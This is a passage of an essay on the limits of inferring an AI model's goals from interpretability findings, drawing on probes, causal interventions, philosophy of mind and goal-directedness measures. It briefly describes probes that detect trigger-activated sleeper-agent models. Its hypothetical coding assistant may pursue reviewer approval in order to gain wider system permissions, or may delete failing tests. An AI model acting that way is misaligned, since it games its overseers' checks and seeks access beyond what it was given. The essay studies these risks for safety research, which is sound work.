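# Why inferring a model's goals from mechanistic findings resists delegation to AI

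## What it takes to get from circuits to a claim about goals

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not write the rules that the trained model follows, and training produces billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can now find meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity and show that some of them affect its output. But much of this work is motivated by safety, and for safety the interesting question is usually what the model is trying to bring about, because a model might behave well in every test for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere.

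Inferring what a model pursues from a pattern inside it is a separate step from finding the pattern. Some argue that people cannot responsibly delegate this step to an AI, however much of the laboratory work they delegate. Assessing this argument requires knowing what the laboratory work produces.

### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, until the last layer predicts the next token. These lists are the model's internal activity. A single position in the list, called a unit, is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units.

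A *feature* is a pattern of this kind that responds to a recognisable property of the input or the task, for example that the text is in French. In the simplest case it is a direction in the space of possible activity, and its strength is the projection of the current activity onto that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for patterns that also affect behaviour. The broader definition is more useful here, because whether a pattern affects behaviour is one of the questions to be settled.

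A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out part of a computation. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together let a model use a pattern from earlier in its prompt.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property. Even very simple probes can work well. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a hidden policy. MacDiarmid's team averaged the model's activity over exchanges in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers no. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above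 99 per cent, on a measure where guessing gets 50, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probe is good at flagging triggered prompts, but it does not explain what the model is doing when it responds to them.

In a *causal intervention*, researchers change a model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. They may delete a component's contribution (ablation), overwrite it with activity recorded on another input (patching), or add a feature's direction while the model generates text (steering).

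### An invented coding assistant

At a hypothetical company, an AI coding assistant proposes software changes, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects each one. An interpretability team finds a feature that tracks whether the reviewer will accept the code. When the team strengthens the feature, the assistant writes different code.

Does the assistant want approval? Does it want correct code, which reviewers tend to approve? Or does it want something that approval brings, such as wider permissions on the company's systems? Before anyone gets to that question there are weaker things to say about the feature, and it helps to keep them apart:

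- *Response claim*: a part responds to X. The feature is strong when the reviewer is going to accept the code.
- *Effect claim*: the part causes Y. Strengthening the feature changes the code.
- *Use claim*: the model uses the part to choose its actions. When the assistant decides between two ways of fixing a bug, it consults this feature.
- *Goal claim*: the model pursues Z. The assistant is after approval, and will go after it in situations that nobody has tested.

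Each of these goes beyond the evidence that would establish the one before it.

### Where the evidence stops

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain part of the problem using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (on this particular occasion, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. In their example, y is whether the model refuses a request and h is the activity at some layer. A probe can show that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), which means that the activity helps predict refusal. But this would also be true if an earlier layer caused both the activity and the refusal, and h had no effect on the refusal.

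The coding assistant's feature may also play no part in its behaviour. Perhaps it tracks the length of the proposed change, and reviewers like short changes. Or perhaps it does track acceptance, but nothing downstream uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists met this difficulty earlier. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

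Interventions can test whether a feature is idle, meaning that it has no effect on the model's output. The experimenter sets the activity at a layer to a chosen value h′ and measures the probability of refusal, p(y | do(h = h′)). If this differs from the ordinary rate, the activity at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

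Showing that a part affects a model's behavior doesn't show what the part is for. Hu and colleagues therefore separate causal relevance from causal role. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but destroying the region permanently causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Something like the reverse happens in language models. When an experimenter removes an attention head, later components partly compensate, so a head that the model normally relies on may look unimportant.

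The feature in the coding assistant might be a forecast ("the reviewer will accept this") or an aim ("make this something the reviewer will accept"). Strengthening a forecast might lead the assistant to stop polishing, while strengthening an aim might lead it to polish more. Either could change the code, so observing a change doesn't show which one the feature is. To support a claim about how the model uses the feature, the team has to state what operation it thinks the feature performs, work out what else should change and what should stay the same, and test those predictions.

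*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gets a good part of the way from circuits to a claim about goals. The researchers gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome, and looked for an internal encoding of the sub-task it was about to carry out. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads. When they added those outputs to a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way, its description matched the coming code about nine times in ten, three tokens before that code began. When they moved the encoding into a C++ program, it set off the same operation 96 per cent of the time, in different syntax. When they made a wider set of 250 heads read a different task list partway through, the model switched to the next sub-task on the substituted list in about 94 per cent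 of cases.

This is much better evidence than an effect alone. The encoding comes before the action, its content matches the action, and changing what the heads read redirects the action in the predicted way. The model's performance stayed largely intact when the researchers blinded the 122 heads to the task, and fell sharply only when they blinded all 250, so the model evidently has backup routes for that information. Still, it looks reasonable to claim that the model uses the encoding.

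A goal claim is another matter, because the sub-tasks came from the prompt. The experiment shows how a model keeps to a list that somebody gave it, and leaves open what, if anything, it would pursue across situations where nobody had supplied a list. (Whether the encoding itself deserves the name "goal" depends, as Sen Sharma and colleagues say, on one's theory of goals.)

Even if the team is right that the coding assistant's feature tracks acceptance and affects the code, and that the assistant uses it in choosing what to write, those findings fit at least three goals. The assistant may be seeking approval. It may be seeking correct code, since a competent reviewer's verdict is good evidence of correctness and therefore useful to predict. Or it may be seeking wider permissions, which it gets through approval. These goals call for different behavior when the reviewer is careless or dislikes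 a correct fix, or when approval stops bringing permissions. The team's findings come from ordinary working days on which none of this happened.

Even counterfactual evidence, the highest level of Pearl's causal ladder, is not enough to establish a claim about a model's goals. A counterfactual result concerns one input, such as whether a particular change would have produced a refusal on a given prompt. Joshi and colleagues note that extending the result to other inputs requires a model of the underlying structure. A claim about goals depends on that extension because it is a claim about what the AI would do on other inputs.

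Even extensive reverse engineering may not lead to the right explanation, judging by the record on much smaller problems. Barez and colleagues recount the case of networks trained on group operations, a family of well-defined tasks whose answers mathematicians already know. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and gave a broader one that incorporated both.

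### Why people want to delegate the step

Researchers have turned to AI because the work is slow and there are too few of them to do it all by hand. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary, have recovered millions of features from large models. Developers also keep releasing and retraining models, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

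In the standard pipeline, which Barez and colleagues describe, one AI system reads passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. Another uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the description is scored on how well the predictions match the actual activity. Later systems choose and run the analysis tools themselves. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that such descriptions can score well even on random structure, so the scores need careful interpretation. The pipeline also produces claims about what features respond to, not claims about goals. Barez and colleagues recommend that machines extract, rank, explain and run causal checks, while people define the scope, audit samples, investigate failures and, at the end, "interpret implications and make decisions". Making a claim about a model's goals would fall under that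 last human task.

Delegating the interpretive step means relying on an AI's claim about a model's goals without a person rebuilding the case for it. Suppose a company gives the coding assistant access to its production systems because an AI reported that "it wants correct code". Even if someone read the report and asked the AI questions, the company has delegated the step if nobody worked through the reasoning from the findings to that claim. Relying on others in this way can be reasonable. A hospital can rely on its laboratory's blood tests without repeating them because technicians have run the machine on samples whose contents they knew.

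### The argument against delegation

The case that goal claims are different has three premises:

1. Getting from mechanistic findings to a goal claim takes conceptual choices that the findings do not settle.
2. Goals lack ground truth: there is no independently known list of a model's goals against which to score an investigator's claims.
3. Checking a goal claim takes the same judgement as making it.

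Therefore, nobody can verify a delegated goal claim without doing the work that delegation was meant to save.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the material for the premise about conceptual choices. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, though researchers often look for one. Sparse autoencoders yield finer or coarser features depending on the experimenter's settings, with no principled way to choose between them, and different divisions may suit different purposes. Someone also has to decide whether a pattern's causes, its effects, or its relations to other patterns make it about a reviewer's acceptance rather than about code that looks acceptable. Representing that something is so also differs from intending to make it so, which is the earlier distinction between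 a forecast and an aim. Williams and colleagues say it is highly controversial whether models have beliefs, goals or intentions at all in the relevant sense.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. An observer can usually explain an animal's behaviour roughly correctly by starting from feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, but there is no such agreed list of drives for language models. Several attributions of beliefs and goals might also predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest, in which case there may be no fact about which of them the model really has. The argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody has ground truth for checking such attributions.

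The premise about checking is close to a worry that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise about alignment research in general in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They single out hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their main examples is drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from indirect evidence, such as probes of its internal activity. They add that training an AI on human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. So a reviewer who finds an AI's claim about a model's goals convincing has learned less than she might think, even if the AI was not trying to mislead anyone.

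By contrast, automated researchers can already do useful alignment work when the results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports such work on ten alignment failures, and limits its conclusions to tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

The conclusion is that nobody could tell whether an AI investigator had identified the coding assistant's goal correctly, even if it did so every time. This depends mainly on the premises about ground truth and checking. With an answer key, people could score the investigator on known cases and trust it on new ones, as the hospital does with its laboratory. If checking a claim were easier than making one, they could check the claims one at a time. The premise about conceptual choices explains why further measurement would not supply an answer key or an easier way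 to check.

All three premises are disputed. Someone who only wants to predict what the coding assistant will do may deny that they must first make a deep conceptual choice. Researchers can train a goal into a model, so they know the correct answer for that model at least. People often check a prediction without retracing the reasoning behind it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves discuss splitting a hard judgement into parts that a person can assess, though they think existing methods may fail when the pieces of evidence share errors.

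## Deciding what counts as a goal

The company with the coding assistant cannot avoid philosophy by asking only what the assistant will do next. That approach already favours one well-known account, on which having a goal is just being predictable in the right way. Other accounts treat a goal as part of the best interpretation of a whole agent, or as a particular kind of state inside it. These differences seldom matter in everyday judgements about people, but they can determine what a finding about a language model shows.

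### Goals as the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone could predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational player that wants to win and asking what such a player would do. Dennett called the third strategy the *intentional stance*. He held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and across a wide range really has beliefs and desires, because having them amounts to being predictable in that way.

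Dennett's view limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to a system. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which he compares an Earthling, who predicts people from what they believe and want, with a Martian, who charts their physical paths. The Earthling's success would look miraculous to anyone who lacked the strategy. Dennett says that the patterns it relies on impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", whatever the physical details. Someone who attributes the wrong desires misses the pattern and predicts badly.

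Anyone can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 65 degrees, which makes thermostats an awkward case for deciding what counts as a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that attributing a want must unite behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that it wants food unites them. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Under this condition, tracing all of a model's apparent pursuit of approval to one simple circuit would weaken the case for calling approval a goal, though many interpretability researchers would take that circuit as the best possible evidence of one.

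Predictions used for safety have to cover situations that nobody has tested. So even followers of Dennett have reason to look inside the model, since knowing how it produces its behaviour may help predict which patterns will persist. For them, an internal finding is evidence about future behaviour and doesn't independently settle what the model's goals are.

### Goals as the best interpretation

The philosopher David Lewis thought that internal facts could matter more directly. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him, including how he would respond if things were different. On his account, the correct attributions are those that best satisfy six principles, two of which matter most here. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should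 give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity is that the interpreter should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had given Karl's evidence and training.

Rationalization alone leaves many interpretations open because different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behavior. If the coding assistant deletes a failing test, it may want approval and believe that the reviewer will not look, or it may just as well want correct code and believe that the test was wrong. Charity and the other principles have to narrow the choice.

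Donald Davidson addressed the same problem in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). He argued that an interpreter cannot start from detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and so has to work out what the words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's has every physical fact, internal and external, a contrast Chalmers (2025) draws in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. For either interpreter, the assistant's statement that it wants correct code is more behaviour to interpret. Lewis objected that Davidson's method relied too much on language and too little on other behaviour. The objection applies with some force to studying a language model mainly by asking it questions.

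Lewis's version has room for mechanistic findings, but he took its principles from the everyday theory of persons, which he called "a mass of platitudes of common sense". He wanted scientific discoveries kept out of those principles because including them would change the subject. Nobody has a comparable stock of platitudes about language models, and it is hard even to say what an interpreter would have wanted in the assistant's place.

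Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that the right interpretation of Karl depends on others of his kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state normally stores a particular number in register 17. A defective calculator might enter that state without the usual effects, and Lewis held that it would still have the number in the register. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that plays the fame-wanting role in other people, even if that state does not play the same role in him.

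Developers copy language models more exactly than factories copy calculators, but it is still unclear what kind the coding assistant belongs to. The kind might be all copies with the same weights, all models descended from the same base model, or all assistants that do this job. Lewis accepted that when the kind is unclear, or when several interpretations tie for best, the attitudes are indeterminate to that extent.

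Philosophers disagree about how much indeterminacy to expect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces a line of argument, beginning with W. V. Quine, that no interpretation is ever uniquely correct. Lewis conceded that a compulsive thief's confused desires might have no single best description, but he did not accept that two different sets of attitudes could both fit all the principles perfectly. Anyone who proved that they could, he wrote, would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". That attitude may be right for a philosopher, but it doesn't help someone writing instructions for an AI investigator, who can't include constraints that nobody has found yet.

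### Goals as internal states

Interpretability researchers often use "goal" more literally, to mean a state inside the model that represents an outcome and steers the model towards it. This is a representational account of goals. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle*, which is the pattern of activity, from the *content*, which is what the pattern represents. The word "feature" tends to be used for both.

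Chalmers groups theories of content around two ideas, information and use. On the information view, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, perhaps those of training. On the use view, a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. Few philosophers think either idea is enough on its own. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

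Researchers can know what a model is representing without knowing whether it is a goal. Suppose they find that features for *kill* and for *humans* are both active. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they knew which, the proposition could be a forecast, an aim, or something the model is only supposing. Chalmers therefore argues for *propositional interpretability*, which explains a model in terms of its attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards whole propositions. His long-term target is a *thought log*, a system that takes the computational facts about a model and lists its attitudes as they change. In his toy example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

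Lewis had said that solving for Karl was not a real-life task, partly because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a model. But they lack a theory for deriving attitudes from those facts, and he says that nothing close to a complete one exists. He doesn't insist that models have minds. Even a thermostat has a goal in the broad sense he intends, so he disagrees with anyone who accepts the unity condition.

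He also remarks that existing work has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. One of his examples is a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers decoded the position of the pieces from its internal activity, then altered that activity to encode a white piece where there had been a black one. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, because its activity carries information about the pieces and the network uses that information to choose moves. The result doesn't identify any goal the network has in playing.

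There may also be no goal state to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracks the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice do not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A model that worked this way could pursue something quite reliably, and a search for an internal goal would still find nothing.

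### Two attempts at measurement

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high when we can predict a system's choices much better by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing.

The investigator lists the system's decisions, the information available at each one, and a utility function U that scores outcomes. The system's policy π gives the probability of each choice in each situation. For every level of success that is possible under U, the investigator finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This gives a family of predictors q, from hopeless to perfect, which assume nothing about the system except how well it does at U. The score is the margin by which the best predictor in the family beats a uniform guess:

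MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best predictor in the family also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because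 its behaviour depends on the cheese just as closely.

When the utility function is unknown, the procedure can search for the one that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a larger grid, widening the rewarded region from one square to four and testing an optimal policy each time. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell because more policies would have done well by luck. The score from the search stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. The search therefore found a narrower goal than the one that had shaped the policy.

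The answer also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures. With a flexible enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. If the investigator leaves out the outcome the system depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes only the situations in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that mechanistic methods might eventually help with both problems, by revealing which outcomes a network's algorithm responds to and what would persist in new conditions. In 2024 they judged that these methods were still at a very early stage.

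Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look inside the system, though they too take their definition from the intentional stance. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that scores close to the maximum on it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the reward-based method produces it, divided by the probability that the random method does. Nobody can compute this ratio directly for a system of substantial size, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives probability p to the reward-based one, the ratio is p/(1 − p). In a variant, they compare ordinary reward functions with *sparse* ones, which reward only a few states and so should require more planning.

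Xu and Rivera extended this to language models by fine-tuning copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token, and others from their errors on one random token in each sequence, as a stand-in for sparse reward. They trained a classifier on the copies' activations, and it also separated the two kinds among copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the two kinds.

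The classifier evidently detects how Xu and Rivera spread the training signal over the text. How much that has to do with goals depends on whether errors on a few tokens are analogous to rewards in a few states. Their simpler experiments give mixed support for this analogy. In small random environments, their classifiers could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. In a taxi-driving game, a classifier could tell them apart, but tests of whether it was responding to goal-directedness were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish when definitions vary. Even a perfect version of their classifier would show only how goal-directed a model is, not what its goal is.

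### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it.

Part of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may or may not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. Anyone who states a goal as a list of conditions could state another by adding one more condition, and in general it is very hard to tell which of the two a system is directed at. MacDermott and colleagues' widening region is a small example. The coding assistant might be seeking approval from this reviewer, any reviewer, or whoever controls its permissions.

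Different systems, and different parts of one system, can also implement the same goal in quite different ways, a difficulty known as *multiple realisability*. Someone observing only behaviour can ignore this, but a probe trained to detect cheese-seeking inside some mice may miss it in another mouse.

Goals may also depend partly on the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. They count it as directed towards cheese, although its internal states do not fully encode that goal. This counts against inferring goals from internal states only if "goal" has a single sense. Lewis had earlier distinguished the attitudes "in the head" that govern behaviour from ordinary descriptions that also depend on a person's surroundings. In the first sense the mouse wants yellow things, and an experimenter could confirm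 this with a yellow brick. That sense is usually the one that matters for safety, because it helps predict behaviour when the surroundings change.

Some of their other cases are less worrying. They describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so moving at random is as good as any strategy, though they allow that this depends on how the problem is set up. MEG is zero here because every policy does equally well and the best predictor is a uniform guess. That looks right. Their example of two mice that respond to each other is harder to dismiss. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable as the number of options grows. A coding assistant and a reviewer who learn each other's habits would pose much the same problem.

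Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They drew synthetic data from different pairs of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and made each task simple enough that every network was sure to learn it. They then trained probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a statistically sound result, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

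It is hard to conclude much about large agents from this experiment. A network that sorts points into two classes takes no actions and has no outcome to bring about, so it has a goal only in a very weak sense. The probes also used raw weights, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study and intervene on the activations that weights produce on particular inputs. A network's weights completely determine how it classifies every point, so they contained the information that the probes failed to extract. Anyone who ran the networks on labelled samples from both tasks could probably have told which task each had learned, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' own limitations may explain the failure. The experiment does support the warning that networks that do the same task need not have weights that resemble each other in any simple way. The Othello result suggests that activations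 can be more informative than weights.

Someone could accept that goal-directedness is elusive in theory and still treat the assumptions about goals and agents as useful heuristics, and the measures as one more tool. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this reply to their position and are open to it as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the methods only where they fit, though they would rather study how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations than try to detect goals. The reply seems right to a point. A score that reliably predicted bad behaviour would be useful whatever its philosophical standing, but someone would have to show that it was reliable for models like the one in question.

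### Three verdicts on the coding assistant

Suppose that the interpretability team learns one more thing about the acceptance feature: when they strengthen it, the assistant stops revising its code sooner.

A follower of Dennett would try attributing different goals to the assistant. An assistant would stop early if it wanted approval and was sure of getting it. It would also stop early if it wanted correct code and treated likely acceptance as a sign of correctness, or if it wanted the permissions that come with approval. On this view, if these attributions predict equally well in all the situations that matter, there is no further fact about which is right, and the team can use whichever is most convenient.

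MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are connected to an outcome only through an intermediate outcome, the system's MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate one. So if the assistant's code affects its permissions only through the reviewer's verdict, permissions can never score higher than approval. A team that took the highest-scoring outcome to be the assistant's goal would never single out permissions, even if permissions were its only goal.

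Someone who follows Lewis would ask for more facts, such as how the developers trained the assistant and how other copies behave. With only the team's results, they would probably decide by applying Lewis's principle of Charity. A conscientious programmer in the assistant's place would want code that works, and would treat a competent reviewer's likely verdict as evidence that the code works. On this reading, the assistant wants correct code and the feature is one of its beliefs. A safety team should be wary of this answer because it is the most comforting one available and rests on a principle Lewis designed for people.

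On the representational account, whether the feature counts as a goal depends on its role. A forecast of acceptance that helps the assistant decide when to stop is working as a belief. If the assistant compares the forecast with some internal target, that target might be a goal, but the team has not found one, so they can't yet claim to have identified a goal.

Nobody here has misread the data, and repeating the experiment would not bring the three sides any closer.

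### What to tell an AI investigator

Once someone has chosen an account of what counts as a goal, an AI can do much of the work of applying it. An *investigator agent*, an AI system that chooses and runs its own experiments on another model, could compute MEG for each outcome on a list and search for an internal target that the assistant compares with its forecast. A person could check whether the agent had followed the instructions.

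An agent told only to "find the goal" also has to use some account of what counts as a goal, and it may choose one without saying so. If it reports that the assistant's goal is to write correct code, the reader cannot tell whether it found an internal target, compared predictions, or interpreted the assistant's behavior charitably. Two agents could report different goals from the same data without either making an error a reviewer could identify.

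The company could choose the account of goals in advance, or require the agent to declare the one it used. People could make this particular choice once and reuse it for many models, which weakens the premise that conceptual choices hinder delegation. A company deciding whether to grant access to its production systems mostly needs to know what the assistant will do there, so an account based on predicting behavior in a stated range of situations would be a sensible start.

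Somebody has to make other choices again for each new model: which outcomes to list, how finely to describe them, and which situations to include. If nobody lists permissions, the agent may return a high score for approval, and the company won't be able to tell from that score that permissions were left out.

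## Testing whether an internal representation works as a goal

Suppose the company has chosen an account of goals and listed the outcomes it cares about, permissions included. Someone, whether a person or an investigator agent, now has to find out whether anything inside the assistant represents one of those outcomes and steers the assistant towards it. The work has a natural order, and each step guards against a particular mistake:

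1. *Decode the candidate representation from the model's activity.* This guards against crediting the model with information it doesn't have.
2. *Change the candidate and see whether actions follow.* This guards against treating information that the model merely carries as information that it uses.
3. *Repeat the tests in new settings.* This guards against mistaking a habit that suits familiar conditions for a goal.
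4. *Separate a goal stated in the prompt from one the model brings with it.* This guards against attributing to the model a goal that a user gave it a moment earlier.

Most of the evidence about these steps comes from small networks that play games, where researchers can work out the best move and know roughly what a good player should track. In one recent study that applied the same methods to a language model, decoding representations worked much better than changing them.

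### Decoding the candidate

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned the game by trial and error makes plans. They first had to guess what its plans would consist of. They guessed that, for each square, the network would represent the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes to read both directions from the network's activity at that square.

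A probe can succeed by working out the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the raw board. These did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. If it does, it is probably memorising words.

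A probe may also detect something that correlates with the property it is named for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activity encodes which word the model is processing. A failed probe is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

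An AI can train these probes and baselines from a specification. Writing the list of concepts is harder to delegate, for the same reason that writing the list of outcomes is.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied this approach to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They drew grids as text, with one token per square, and told the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They showed the model the whole grid, so they could rule out poor memory or incomplete exploration as the cause of a wrong move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes. They made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They found the shortest routes with A*, a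 standard search algorithm.

The model made an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It was always right on open floor and right about two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. The mistakes could mean that the model was not aiming for the goal square, or that it was aiming for it but had an inaccurate internal map of the grid.

Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. They trained a probe to use the activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, together with a square's coordinates, to classify that square as the player, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network used as the probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It correctly labelled 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on grid size, but also labelled several neighbouring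 squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average.

The linear probe's best score, 39 per cent, can't show that the model encodes the map non-linearly, though Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. For any one state of the model, a linear probe that receives a square's coordinates can only divide the grid into solid blocks, at most one for each type of square. Walls run around the edge of these grids and through the middle, so the probe would have done badly however the model stored the layout.

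If the model goes by the decoded map, the moves it gets wrong on the real grid should often be optimal on the decoded one. On average, 58 per cent were. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of direction. This is plausible, but the comparison needs a control, because on open floor two of the four possible moves usually bring the player closer to any given square. Shifting the goal a little at random would therefore also turn some wrong moves into right ones. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded grid may score lower because a blurred map was reduced to a single goal square. Allowing several candidate squares did raise the score, but it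 probably would for any map, since more moves then count as optimal.

They also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the earlier activity, but it still got only about 7 per cent of five-move sequences entirely right, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which is evidence against the decoder solving the maze itself.

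The map probe's accuracy also fell after the model had reasoned, from 75 to 60 per cent, and the share of goal squares it recognised fell from 83 to 56 per cent, according to Arghal and colleagues' poster. They think reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout of the grid and towards the model's next move.

An investigator who probed only at the moment of action would find a weaker trace of the goal, just after the model had probably used it. An AI can probe every layer and every token, but it will get many different results, and someone has to decide which moment the goal claim is about.

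### Changing the candidate

The distinction between carrying information and using it matters a lot in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relies on with the features that most affect whether a language model answers "true" or "false". Many of the probe's features carried information but had little effect on the answer.

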